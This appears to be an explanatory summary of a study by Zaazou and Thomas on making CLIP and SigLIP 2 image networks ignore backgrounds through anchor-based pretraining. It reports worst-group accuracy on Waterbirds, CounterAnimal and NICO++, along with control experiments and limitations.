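Zaazou and Thomas study a harder version of Waterbirds, in which every training waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. Last-layer retraining can't work here because there are no mismatched pictures to balance the groups with.

Their method relies on a property of CLIP-type networks. The list of numbers that such a network produces for a bird in a forest is close to the sum of its lists for the bird and the forest separately. Before any training on Waterbirds, the method uses this in two steps:

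1. It pastes a cut-out bird onto many random backgrounds and averages the original network's lists. The backgrounds largely average out, leaving an "anchor" that mostly represents the bird.
2. It trains the network to produce the same anchor for that bird on any background.

Zaazou and Thomas then froze the network and trained a new last layer on the perfectly correlated pictures:

| Preparation of the network | CLIP, worst group | SigLIP 2, worst group |
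|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Same pasted pictures, trained with class labels | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Background-invariant pretraining | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The correlation is perfect only in the last step. During pretraining, the network learns from birds on random backgrounds, including waterbirds on land. Both the birds and the backgrounds come from the collections that supply Waterbirds. Such pictures account for about 70% of CLIP's improvement, as the middle row of the table shows. The anchors add another 20 points without using class labels, so the method itself clearly contributes.

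With the usual 95% correlation, it has little advantage over last-layer retraining. With CLIP, it scored 92.1% compared with 91.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Zaazou and Thomas also tested the method on real photographs, using pairs of birds from CounterAnimal and pairs of vehicles from NICO++. When the last layer was trained on perfectly correlated photographs, worst-group accuracy was higher than for the unprepared networks, by more than 10 points on both bird pairs and by 30 points for cars and trucks. The trucks test generalisation well because the pretraining pictures included cars but no trucks.

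The zero-shot results, which involve no new last layer, are less impressive in absolute terms:

| Task | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | CLIP | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds | SigLIP 2 | 50.9% | 59.1% |
| Brambling or bulbul, CounterAnimal | SigLIP 2 | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Car or truck, NICO++ | CLIP | 56.5% | 63.1% |

SigLIP 2 gained more on the photographs of bramblings and bulbuls than on Waterbirds, so the benefit isn't limited to pasted-together images. But accuracy on the worst groups in the photographs is still only 7 to 13 points above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

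A model can score well on pasted pictures but poorly on real photographs, as one of Zaazou and Thomas's control experiments shows. They replaced the anchors with two arbitrary targets, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds. The network still reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on pasted birds, but its accuracy fell to as low as 11.7% on real photographs. It had learned to ignore the backgrounds but had lost much of what it had previously learned about objects.

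The second bird pair from CounterAnimal, ptarmigans and prairie chickens, has a problem that no treatment of the background can solve, because ptarmigans change colour with the seasons. If all the training ptarmigans are on snow, most of them are probably white, so a network that doesn't use the snow as a cue can still learn that ptarmigans are white birds.
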